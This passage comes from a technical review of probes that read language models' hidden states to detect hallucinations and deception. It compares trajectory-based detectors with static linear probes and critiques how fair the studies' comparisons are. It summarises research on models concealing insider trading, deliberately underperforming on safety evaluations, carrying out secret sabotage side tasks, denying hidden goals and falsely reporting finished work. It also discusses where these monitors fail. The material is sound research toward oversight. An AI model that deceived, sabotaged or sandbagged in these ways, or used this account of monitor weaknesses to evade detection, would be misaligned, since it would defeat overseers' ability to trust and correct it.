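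Three further experiments on Gemma 2 suggest where the lead comes from. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with equal weights, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06. With equal weights, the score measures only how evenly the update is spread over the context tokens, so most of the signal doesn't depend on comparing attention with the feed-forward network.

Covering all the layers mattered more. On HaluEval and HotpotQA, ICR Probe did worse than SAPLMA when any third of the layers was removed. On TriviaQA, increasing the classifier's hidden layers from one to four also raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.80, a much larger difference than ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA.

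The best evidence for the score itself comes from a single layer. On HaluEval with Qwen2.5, the raw score at layer 11 had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on whole hidden states. Zhang and colleagues chose that layer after seeing the results for all of them, but the result is still impressive for a single number.

The detector is much less reliable at locating an error within an answer. In one example, the model gave an area as 18.5 hectares when the correct answer was 100. The probe gave the correct word "hectares" a 4% chance of being right and the incorrect digit "8" a 99% chance.

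### Speed and convergence

Mir's detector, Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, is a more direct test of movement because its features include the path's speed and the cosine of its turning angle. It also measures convergence towards what Mir calls a ground-truth embedding, which is a vector from a separate sentence encoder, a small model that summarises a text's meaning. But the encoder receives the same statement as the language model, whether true or false, so its output contains no independent information about the truth.

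That information comes from the labels. Mir trains two small networks to map the hidden states and the encoder's output into a shared space. Training pushes the two vectors together if the statement is true and apart if it is false. Their cosine similarity, which Mir calls alignment, is therefore the score of a supervised classifier. The convergence features describe how this score changes with depth. They include the gain in alignment from the first layer to the last and the layer where alignment first reaches 80% of its final value.

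Mir tested the detector on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, using 1,000 examples from TruthfulQA (a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions) and a synthetic set of true and false statements. The detector's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a probe of the final layer.

Movement contributed very little to this result. The average speed was 0.263 for both true and false statements, and the average cosine between successive steps was 0.342 for both. These measurements contradict Mir's hypothesis that true statements follow smoother paths. Final alignment averaged 0.86 for true statements and −0.29 for false ones. Removing speed and turning angle from the detector reduced its AUROC by 0.02, while restricting the detector to the final layer reduced its AUROC by 0.11.

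The overall figure is also probably too high, because Mir reports it for all 1,000 examples, including the 800 used to train the networks that produce the alignment scores. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false statements) was only about 73% on the validation examples during training.

### Displacements against hidden states

Damirchi and colleagues' detector, Truth as a Trajectory, is an LSTM that processes the displacements of every token at every layer. For three of their training sets, they ran a control that the other studies lack, training the same kind of network on the hidden states themselves.

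Damirchi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a question followed by one candidate answer that the model had not written, and trained the LSTM to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. They used nine benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and reported accuracy instead of AUROC. To test transfer, they trained on one benchmark and tested on the other eight. They compared the LSTM with a static baseline, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at the middle layer.

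The table shows the average accuracy on the eight unseen benchmarks. The control in the second row processes each displacement separately and averages the results, which discards the order of the displacements.

| Detector | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 70.5% | 71.0% | 65.1% |
| Displacements without order | 73.2% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
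| LSTM on displacements | 79.3% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| LSTM on hidden states | 83.6% | 76.6% | 69.9% |

The two LSTMs average about the same score, 77.5% with displacements and 76.7% with hidden states. Displacements did much better after training on OpenBookQA, whose prompts include a relevant fact before each question. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the network trained on hidden states learned to rely on that extra text, which would fit their argument that subtraction removes persistent content. But hidden states did better after training on ARC-Challenge, so displacements don't consistently help.

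Both LSTMs beat the linear probe by a wide margin, so most of the improvement comes from something they share. Choosing a better layer for the probe would have added only one or two points. Using more layers seems to help: after training on ARC-Easy, an LSTM that received the last token's displacements from every layer scored 76.1%, almost as much as the full version. One that received every token's displacement, but only at the middle layer, scored 70.8%, no better than the probe.

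The LSTM also beat the control without order information by four to six points. This may mean that order helps, but the gap could also arise because the control is a different kind of network. Scrambling the LSTM's input would isolate the effect of order.

The displacement network's transfer accuracy averaged 70% across eight training sets, compared with 65% for the linear probe. But the probe did better in 26 of the 64 individual transfer tests, several times by more than ten points. The network's average lead shrinks from 5.7 points to 3.2 without StoryCloze, a benchmark where the model must pick the sensible ending to a short story. On Qwen2.5 14B, the lead was about 13 points, though those tests used only four benchmarks, including StoryCloze.

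Some of the transfer results are surprisingly good. The network trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 97% on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, compared with 85% for the network trained on BoolQ itself. A general sign of truth might explain this, but so might some regularity in how the benchmarks present right and wrong answers. Testing a classifier that receives only the text would help distinguish these explanations.

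The same pattern appeared when Damirchi and colleagues trained detectors on toxic text and tested them on ToxiGen, which contains hate speech without obvious slurs. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 72% for the linear probe, 82% for the LSTM on hidden states and 83% for the LSTM on displacements. But on new examples from the training benchmark, the LSTM on hidden states beat the LSTM on displacements for every model.

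### Errors in the middle of an answer

A probe on the last token can miss an error that occurs earlier. In the sentence "The Nile, which flows through Brazil, is one of the longest rivers in the world," the error is "Brazil", but by the final word the model is processing a true statement about the river's length. Attention can bring information about Brazil to that position, but predicting what comes next may require little of it.

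*HD-NDEs* (2025) illustrates this with two answers to the same question that differ only in the middle. It uses PCA to reduce each token's hidden state to one number, then plots the numbers. The two sequences are identical up to the first different word, then separate, and have almost converged again by the last few tokens. The plot shows that an error's trace can be small by the end compared with other variation. It doesn't prove that the trace is gone, because one number captures only part of a hidden state.

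The detector therefore uses the hidden states of every token in the answer, usually from the last layer, compressed to 1,024 dimensions. It treats them as points on a continuous curve and fits a neural differential equation, a neural network that specifies how a summary of the answer changes over time. There are three versions. In the controlled version, a single step is approximately

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + f(z_t)\,(y_{t+1} - y_t)$$

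where $y_t$ is the compressed hidden state of token $t$, $z_t$ is the running summary and $f$ is the trained network. Each change in the summary depends on the displacement between neighbouring tokens. If two neighbouring tokens have the same compressed state, the summary stays the same. A final classifier uses the summaries to estimate whether the answer is false.

The ordinary version omits the displacement and uses $z_{t+1} \approx z_t + f(t, z_t)$. The answer affects $z_t$ only through the starting value $z_0$, which another network computes from the hidden states. The stochastic version adds random noise to each step.

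The main tests used true and false statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions. GPT-4o wrote the opposite of each original statement, changing as few words as possible. The average AUROC across six models and the four topics was 0.62 for SAPLMA, 0.70 for the ordinary version, and 0.76 for both the controlled and stochastic versions.

According to the equations, only the controlled version follows the answer from token to token, but the stochastic version does equally well without using any displacements. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the starting summary, which uses more tokens than SAPLMA, or from a larger classifier. The networks for $f$ have eight or ten layers, and performance increased substantially with more layers.

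The detector had little advantage on four question-answering datasets. With Vicuna 13B, SAPLMA and the controlled version both scored 0.89 on TruthfulQA. They scored 0.85 and 0.86 respectively on TriviaQA, 0.93 and 0.97 on HaluEval, and 0.93 and 0.94 on Natural Questions. The researchers had selected pairs of right and wrong answers with very different wording, and they suggest that the last token was therefore enough to tell them apart. The contrast supports their explanation of when a last-token probe fails.

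The large gains on the statements may have another explanation. *HD-NDEs* gives an example in which "The earth orbits the sun" is changed to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." If most of the false statements contain a negation and most of the true ones don't, a detector that receives every token can succeed by recognising "doesn't" or "not", which would be harder for a last-token probe. The paper doesn't report a test with a text classifier, which could have ruled this out.

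### Unequal comparisons

Each of the four detectors had access to hidden states that its static competitor did not.

| Detector | Static competitor | Same layers? | Same tokens? | Same labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | SAPLMA at chosen layers | No | No | Yes |
| Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics | Probe of the final layer | No | Not described | Not described |
| Truth as a Trajectory | Linear probe of the middle layer, last token | No | No | Yes |
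| HD-NDEs | SAPLMA at the last layer, last token | Yes | No | Yes |

The comparison in *HD-NDEs* comes closest to being fair. On Vicuna 13B, the researchers repeated the test on company statements at five layers, giving SAPLMA and the new detector the same layer each time. The controlled version of the detector led by 0.09 to 0.12 at every layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain its advantage. They also tested a static probe on the tokens most likely to contain the answer, instead of the last token, and it averaged 0.63, barely better than SAPLMA. This suggests that moving a static probe to a different token isn't enough to match the new detector, but using the average or maximum over all tokens might be.

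Tests on unfamiliar data provide some further support for the trajectory detectors. After training on companies, facts and cities, SAPLMA scored 0.65 on statements about inventions, the probe of the answer tokens scored 0.69, and the three new versions scored between 0.80 and 0.84. But GPT-4o used the same method to produce false statements on every topic, so a detector that relied on negation would transfer equally well.

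Zhang and colleagues tested how well ICR Probe transfers between datasets. On Gemma 2, its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% when the test dataset differed from the training dataset, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. On Llama 3, ICR Probe transferred well among HaluEval, SQuAD and HotpotQA but poorly to TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.63, 0.57 or 0.59 depending on the training set, compared with 0.73 when it was trained on TriviaQA. Mir states that Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics stays above 85% accuracy on unfamiliar topics but gives no detailed results.

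Most of these tests also don't examine errors the model makes itself. Mir, Damirchi and colleagues, and HD-NDEs all have models process statements or answers from a dataset, which shows whether hidden states differ between true and false text. A model that knows the Nile doesn't flow through Brazil might represent the opposite claim as false when reading it. If a model makes that claim because it believes it, its hidden states might not show that the claim is false. Damirchi and colleagues leave errors in a model's own reasoning to future work.

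### When a true and a false answer part

A different approach is to have one model produce both true and false answers to the same prompt. This removes differences between questions and shows when a detector could first distinguish the two outcomes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. An automatic check searched the completions for expected right and wrong phrases. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions.

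One of these prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". The model gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, in three completions and named Yangon, the former capital, in 17. Prompts with a false premise, such as one placing the Amazon in Europe, also tended to produce both right and wrong completions, because the model sometimes corrected the premise and sometimes accepted it.

Runs of the same prompt had identical hidden states until the model chose its first token. After that token, the average next-token predictions for the correct and hallucinated runs differed substantially for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. For the other two, both arithmetic problems, this took one more token.

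This largely follows from how language models work, because two runs can't differ until the model samples different tokens, and after that they have different inputs. The early split therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contained a decision to hallucinate. Akarlar acknowledges that the experiment measures the effects of the split, not its cause.

The result does set a limit on monitors that run before the model answers. When the model samples its answers at random, such a monitor gives every run of the same prompt the same score. That score may identify the Myanmar prompt as risky, but it can't predict which three of the 20 answers will be right.

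Estimating the risk does seem possible. Akarlar trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict how often each prompt leads to a hallucination. At the best layer, its predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.78, and it identified prompts that usually lead to hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.91. However, the probe appears to have mostly recognised types of prompt, such as questions about invented theorems. Within each type, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for false-premise prompts and 0.45 for factual prompts, though the last figure could be due to chance because there were only 14 factual prompts.

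### Patching hidden states in each direction

Akarlar then used activation patching to test whether the hidden states affect the outcome. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and lets the model continue. In the main experiment, Akarlar replaced the newest token's hidden state at one layer, one step into the answer. Each of the 28 layers got 24 trials in each direction, three for each of eight prompts.

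Putting a hidden state from a hallucinated run into a correct run led to a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer and 68.5% on average across layers. Doing the reverse led to a correct answer in 33.3% of trials at the best layer and 16.0% on average.

Akarlar explains the difference using attractors. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state or set of states that nearby paths move toward, and its basin is the region where paths lead to it. For example, a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a small push, and only a large push sends it over the rim. On this account, a hallucination is a deep basin that the model enters easily and has difficulty leaving.

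But the asymmetry may only reflect how often the model gets these prompts wrong. When Akarlar ran the prompts again without a patch, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a patch disrupted a run and made the model choose its answer again, most of the new answers would be wrong, whether the patch came from a correct run or a hallucinated one. To rule this out, Akarlar would need to patch unrelated states into correct runs and show that they cause fewer hallucinations than states from hallucinated runs do. The reported controls cover only attempts to correct a wrong answer.

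The evidence for correction is weak too. Patching in states from a different prompt, or from another hallucinated run, produced a correct answer 12.5% of the time, not much below the 16.0% average for the real patches. The 33.3% figure comes from the best of 28 layers. Its difference from the unpatched rate has a p-value of 0.025, but chance could easily produce one such result among that many layers, which is why Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

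Repeated measurements also vary a lot. Patching layer 20 at the first step corrected 12.5%, 20.8% or 29.2% of answers in different parts of the paper, and corrupted 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in a later one. Akarlar found that patching four steps in a row raised the correction rate from 12.5% to 33.3% and took this as a sign of a deep basin, but with 24 trials the increase is from three corrected answers to eight.

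A convincing test for an attractor would push the hidden state by different amounts and measure whether it returns. If there is an attractor, the effect of small pushes should fade over the next few tokens, while pushes beyond some threshold should move the path permanently to the other answer. Akarlar mentions similar preliminary work, in which the model restored a hallucination-related direction within two or three steps of its removal. But the wrong words were still in the text, so the model could have recomputed the direction from them.

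The experiment therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that an early word can commit a model to a false answer, and that later text usually continues from it. "Attractor" is a reasonable metaphor for this, but the patching results come from one small model and don't establish the dynamics that the term implies.

### An anomaly test on ordinary questions

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting gives the clearest negative result. Its score $D$ measures how unusual the last prompt token's displacements are compared with those of normal prompts. Min and colleagues had models answer the 817 questions in TruthfulQA in multiple-choice form, and tested whether $D$ separated the questions they got wrong from the ones they got right. The reference examples came from the same benchmark.

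| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of $D$ | AUROC of the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Higher scores were weakly associated with lower accuracy on two models. On Qwen2.5, accuracy fell steadily from 48% in the quarter of questions with the lowest scores to 30% in the quarter with the highest. On Llama 3, it fell from 36% to 21%, though not steadily. On Gemma 2, accuracy was best on the questions with the highest scores.

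This failure is unsurprising, because an anomaly test detects prompts that differ from normal ones. A backdoor trigger, jailbreak template or injected instruction adds something strange to the input, which shifts the hidden states. But a question about a common misconception is an ordinary input, and the model may process it exactly as it processes a question it can answer. It gets the answer wrong because it learned the misconception or never learned the fact.

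The choice of reference examples makes the task harder still. Llama 3 got 71% of the questions wrong, and Min and colleagues do not report removing those questions from the reference set. If they kept them, most of the "normal" examples were questions the model would get wrong. Using only questions the model answers correctly might have helped, but those questions could also differ from the rest in topic or wording.

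Despite this result, the prompt's hidden states may still contain information about future errors. Akarlar's probe, which was trained on labels, detected some, at least about which types of prompt are risky. An anomaly test has no labels, so it can detect such information only if the risky prompts also happen to be unusual.

Min and colleagues propose that hallucinations cause dispersion instead of displacement. "Displacement" here means a shift of the whole profile of layer scores away from its normal centre, not a step between two layers. "Dispersion" means that the scores within the profile are unusually spread out. If the normal centre is zero, a profile of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has shifted by 2 with no spread, while one of 2, −2, 2 and −2 averages zero but has a large spread.

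The evidence for this varies between models. On Llama 3, the average spread across layers was 0.75 for questions answered wrongly and 0.67 for those answered correctly (p = 0.0002). On Qwen2.5, the averages were 0.72 and 0.68, a borderline result (p = 0.06). On Gemma 2, they were almost identical, at 0.80 and 0.81.

Even on Llama 3, the difference may be too small for a useful detector. At the eight layers where the scores of wrongly answered questions varied significantly more, their variance was 1.73 times as high on average. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same centre, flagging the most extreme scores at one such layer would give an AUROC of

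$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{1.73} \approx 0.59$$

Combining layers could improve on this if the layers carried independent information. But $D$ already combines them, and it responds to some kinds of dispersion, since it rises sharply when correlated layers have opposite scores. Min and colleagues have not yet built a detector designed for dispersion.

Greater spread isn't a general sign of error either. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry of Divergence* that the hidden states of AI agents spread out less over the turns of a conversation when the agent went on to fail. They compared the states turn by turn because failed conversations lasted longer and, they warn, a longer path turns more and spreads further whatever the outcome. Paths across layers avoid this problem, but a detector that measures spread over the tokens of an answer would need a similar control.

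## Detecting deception: what has been tested and what has not

Deception is harder to label than jailbreaks or hallucinations, because the words alone don't show whether a false statement is a lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that writes two sentences by flipping coins. One coin determines whether the text contains a promise to trade on insider information, and the other whether it contains a promise to admit this to the user or to hide it. A quarter of the time, the text contains promises to trade and to hide it, so anyone labeling by output alone would call the program deceptive, even though it chose both sentences at random.

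Experiments on real models have a similar difficulty. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five scenarios where a model can profit from deception without being told to deceive, and where fixed rules determine the label. In one scenario, a guide who is paid per instruction directs an explorer through a maze, and any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive. They acknowledge that, under this rule, a guide who is just bad at mazes would also be labelled deceptive.

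Many studies tell the model to lie because this makes labelling easier. Attention can then carry the instruction into the hidden states of all later tokens, where a detector may pick it up. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that telling Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to deceive caused large shifts in their internal features, mostly in the early and middle layers. A lie that a model chooses in order to reach a goal involves no such instruction and may produce different hidden states, so a detector that catches instructed lies may miss it.

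### What static probes achieve

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set the baseline for later work. The researchers tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

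They still considered this insufficient for a robust defence. Harmless examples from ordinary chat are also easy to classify. An honest answer about a suspicious trade might score much higher than an answer about a recipe, so the false-positive rate could be well above 1% in the situations where a monitor matters most.

Detection rates can also fall quickly as the threshold gets stricter. *AgentDecept* (2026) studied AI agents that use tools under pressure, and its linear probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.98. The probe detected 57% of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it flagged 1%. For a broader target that included concealment and equivocation, the AUROC was 0.94, and the detection rate was 36% with 2% of neutral turns flagged.

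In that test, Gemini behaved deceptively, but the probe was applied to the hidden states of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The researchers obtained those states by replaying Gemini's runs through GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM-4.7-Flash had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so the probe must have responded to evidence in the text. A high AUROC on deception data therefore doesn't show that a probe has found a belief that contradicts the output.

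Boxo and colleagues trained probes on arguments for right and wrong exam answers. The probes performed near chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on ordinary models with 7 billion or more. The best result came from a model trained to reason. Pooling the hidden states of all the tokens gave lower accuracy than using the last token alone.

They then removed the direction that the probe used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. In the larger models, accuracy fell to chance only after tens of rounds, and in two of them only after nearly 100. These models may represent deception in many ways, or the wrong arguments may have differed from the right ones in many respects, such as tone and vocabulary, any of which the probe could have used.

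### Kinds of lie on which probes fail

A probe trained on one kind of lie can do worse than guessing on another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several types of probe on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, along with other labelled examples, and tested them on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench. The table shows the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at two depths. The last column is for a new probe trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the other half.

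| Kind of lie | 20% of the way up | 66% of the way up | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Trained to deny knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

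The probes in the last column also had the advantage of using a token from a follow-up question about whether the model had deceived the user. But a probe trained on the general mixture scored only 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge using the same token, compared with 0.95 for the probe in the last column, so the information was available at that token but the general probe had learned the wrong rule for using it.

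Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to treat cautious language as honest, and so would give low scores to lies that sound like refusals. Their results don't distinguish these explanations. Probes that could combine features in more complex ways did not consistently outperform the linear one, so a more elaborate classifier alone doesn't solve the problem.

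### FIBS and its grid probe

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve the transfer problem with more varied data and larger probes. They narrowed the target from deception to knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes are false. This target ignores whether the model intends to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

They accept three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in a tool's output; the model gives one answer under neutral conditions and another under pressure; or its training required it to learn the fact. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), uses facts that are established in the conversation or widely known, so the same labels can be used for many models. It contains 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, ranging from short exchanges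 to deception games. Based on an AI-assisted check, an estimated 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probes, all using the same six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The table describes each probe and gives its AUROC for detecting sabotage by agents running on Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot.

| Probe | Tokens used | How it combines layers | Trainable numbers | AUROC |
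|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | Averages separate scores | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Last one | Averages separate scores | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | All in the last exchange, without order | Joins the hidden states | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Grid ("axial") | All in the last exchange, in order | Applies attention across them | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The grid probe is a small transformer. It compresses each hidden state to 256 numbers. If the last exchange has 20 tokens, this gives a grid of 20 tokens by six layers, with one compressed state in each cell. At each layer, the probe uses attention to combine each token's state with those of earlier tokens. Then, at each token, it uses attention to combine the states from the six layers. It repeats both steps four times and computes a score from an extra summary vector at the final token.

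The covariance probe is simpler. It joins each token's six hidden states, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and uses the mean and covariance of these numbers across the tokens. Shuffling the tokens after their hidden states have been computed would not change its score.

The probes monitor a mostly scripted exchange. After each action by the agent, the researchers insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not requested, and supply the answer themselves. They run the probe once with "No" as the answer and once with "Yes", and use the difference in scores. This helps remove the effect of features of the situation that raise both scores equally. But the grid therefore covers the model's processing of a question and answer that the researchers wrote, not the path it followed when it decided to act.

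The agent tests came from SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which researchers secretly tell some agents to complete a harmful side task. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that used only the text of the agent's actions. Performance kept improving as the researchers added training data, up to the full dataset. In contrast, Moustafa and colleagues never got their best results by training on their full mixture of lie types, although they sampled only 1,000 examples from it.

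The larger probes' advantage over simple ones was less consistent. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe beat the small neural network despite having half as many trainable parameters, so size doesn't explain its lead. The covariance probe also used more tokens and processed the layers together, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

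The results support using a learned combination of information from many layers and tokens, but they don't show that speed or curvature matters. The grid probe can learn to use differences between layers or tokens, but it can also learn to use positions, and its score doesn't show which it used. The covariance probe did equally well on Kimi K3 without using the order of the tokens, though this doesn't rule out every effect of order, because a token's hidden state can contain information about earlier tokens.

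### Lies that the conversation does not reveal

If a model denies having a hidden goal, nobody can tell from the denial alone whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues call false denials like this introspective falsehoods, and they tested their probes on three kinds.

For the first test, they selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten tries. They then added a hint that favoured another answer and sampled responses until they had both an honest and a dishonest one for each question. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint, and in the main test they also removed the model's reasoning. The grid and covariance probes consistently beat the two probes that used only the last token. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the grid probe was near-perfect.

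On the larger models, a much simpler baseline separated honest from dishonest answers about as well as the grid probe. The researchers asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without help, then compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the influence. The information was therefore available at the output, and detecting it didn't require a detailed analysis of the hidden states.

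The second test used politically sensitive questions to which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A linear probe was thus enough to detect falsehoods that the prompt had not requested. However, the test included only responses that a judge model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made it easier.

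The third test used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The grid probe distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of them. Its median AUROC over all eight was 0.908, slightly below the simple baseline's 0.913.

One comparison used two of these models, only one of which had a particular goal. Both denied having it, and the grid probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This rules out wording as the explanation, but the two models have different weights, which could affect their hidden states for reasons unrelated to lying. In the main test, each model denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, which controls for the weights, but the questions differ. Together, the two comparisons are stronger evidence than either alone.

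The failures raise the labelling problem again. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. As evidence, they cite a separate tool that describes hidden states in words, and a rise in the AUROC to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. The explanation is reasonable, but one could say of almost any missed lie that the model didn't believe it was lying.

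### Movement as a sign of deception

Yang and Buzsaki (2024), in *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, induced 20 models to lie knowingly and identified three stages of refinement in the models' internal representations as the lies developed. To show that this development helps detection, researchers need a detector that tracks changes in hidden states and beats a static probe on the same lies.

Some tests are too easy to show whether one detector is better than another. *Rift* (2026) measured the rank of the hidden states, a count of the directions in which they extend, in three small models. The rank was higher for the instructed lie than for the honest answer on all 92 facts tested. But a linear probe trained on lies about geography also had an AUROC of 1.0 on science and history, so no other detector could have done better. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have recognised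 the prompt template.

In other detectors, the "trajectory" is an average position. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that hit an obstacle, such as a missing file, and either reported it or pretended to have finished the task. They averaged each agent's hidden states over tokens and steps at every layer, then compared these averages with those from earlier honest and deceptive runs. The AUROC was 0.89 just before the decisive step and 0.90 when they left out the seven steps before it.

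This result is encouraging for early warning, but averaging discards the order of the states, and Li and colleagues did not compare their detector with a linear probe. They also ran the agent without random sampling, so each task would normally produce only one outcome. The detector may therefore have learned which tasks lead the model to pretend, even though part of its training discouraged it from relying on the five broad task types.

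Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, did measure movement. The measure adds up the length of each step and its curvature along the path:

$$A' = \sum_i (S_i + \gamma \kappa_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the length of step $i$, measured by how much it changes the scores for possible next tokens, $\kappa_i$ is the curvature at that step, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to curvature. Manson tested two small models on conversations where a user asks whether the assistant should have disclosed something about its earlier recommendation. Three language models then classified the answers as transparent or evasive.

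Manson argues that linear probes would miss natural deception, but did not test one. The groups compared were also very uneven in size. For Llama 3.2 3B with the deceptive prompt, only seven of the 47 answers on which the judges agreed had medium or high transparency. For Gemma 3 1B, all 61 were evasive, leaving nothing to compare. Explanatory answers had higher values of $A'$ than evasive ones, but length may explain the difference if the sum covers more tokens in longer answers.

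Merrill and Srivastava directly compare position with displacement. To find the sentence in a model's written reasoning at which it commits to deceiving, they stopped the reasoning after a sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a commitment if it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points, for example from 20% to 60%.

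They then trained classifiers to recognise these sentences from the final layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence. Some classifiers used the hidden state itself, and others used its change from the previous sentence or from the average of the previous four. In each test, they trained on four scenarios and tested on the fifth. The table gives average AUROCs, with all inputs compressed by PCA.

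| Model | Position | Change from previous sentence | Change from previous four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.628 | 0.591 | 0.597 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.675 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.692 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 0.657 | 0.617 | 0.633 |

Displacement never beat position, even though the task seems well suited to displacement because the label itself marks a change. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty in some of the figures. Changes in attention (which earlier text the model draws on) had an average AUROC of 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 for the attention pattern itself.

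This is evidence against replacing position with displacement to detect these lies. It doesn't show whether adding displacement would improve a detector that already uses position, and it doesn't cover paths through the layers. None of these studies compares speed or curvature with a static probe on the same deception data. Damirchi and colleagues tested their displacement network on question answering and toxic text, not on deception. The case for using speed or curvature to detect lies therefore rests on analogy with jailbreaks and hallucinations, where it is also unclear whether movement produced the gains.

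### A test that would settle the question

A fair test needs honest and deceptive answers with the same wording. But if one model processes the same text twice, its hidden states are identical, so something other than the answer's wording has to differ. In Merrill and Srivastava's card game, a player puts a card face down and announces a rank for it, so the same announcement can be true or false depending on the card.

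| | Announces a queen | Announces a king |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a queen | Honest | Lie |
| Plays a king | Lie | Honest |

If each combination of card and announcement has the same number of examples, neither the card nor the announcement alone predicts the label, so a detector has to use the relation between them. The researchers should let the model choose when to bluff, then select equal numbers of examples from each combination. They should also test a text classifier that receives the same information, because the lie may be obvious to anyone who knows the card.

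The same design works for lies that can't be detected from the text. Two models with different hidden goals could each deny both goals, one at a time, in the same words. Each model would then tell one lie and one truth, and each denial would be a lie from one model and true from the other, so neither the weights nor the wording alone would predict whether a denial was a lie.

All the detectors should receive the same layers, tokens, labels and scaling. The static baselines should include both a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on the combined hidden states, because speed and curvature are nonlinear features. Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide a useful example of this comparison, though they tested probe trajectories on harmfulness and mathematics, not on deception. Their static baseline is the final score of the same probe, so the two methods differ only in whether they use the earlier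 scores.

The test should also include kinds of lie that were left out of training. For example, a detector trained on bluffs and fabrications could be tested on omissions, denials of hazardous knowledge and false reports of finished work. The honest examples should include mistakes, role-play and truthful answers given under the same incentives to lie. Otherwise, the detector could score well by recognising falsehood, fiction or pressure instead of deception.

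The researchers could then add speed and curvature to the best static probe and measure how many more lies it catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. They would repeat the test with speed and curvature computed from the same hidden states in shuffled order. If the probe improves on unfamiliar kinds of lie and shuffling removes the improvement, that would be good evidence that the movement of the hidden states helps detect lies.

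## Position against motion: a comparison with linear probes on prompts

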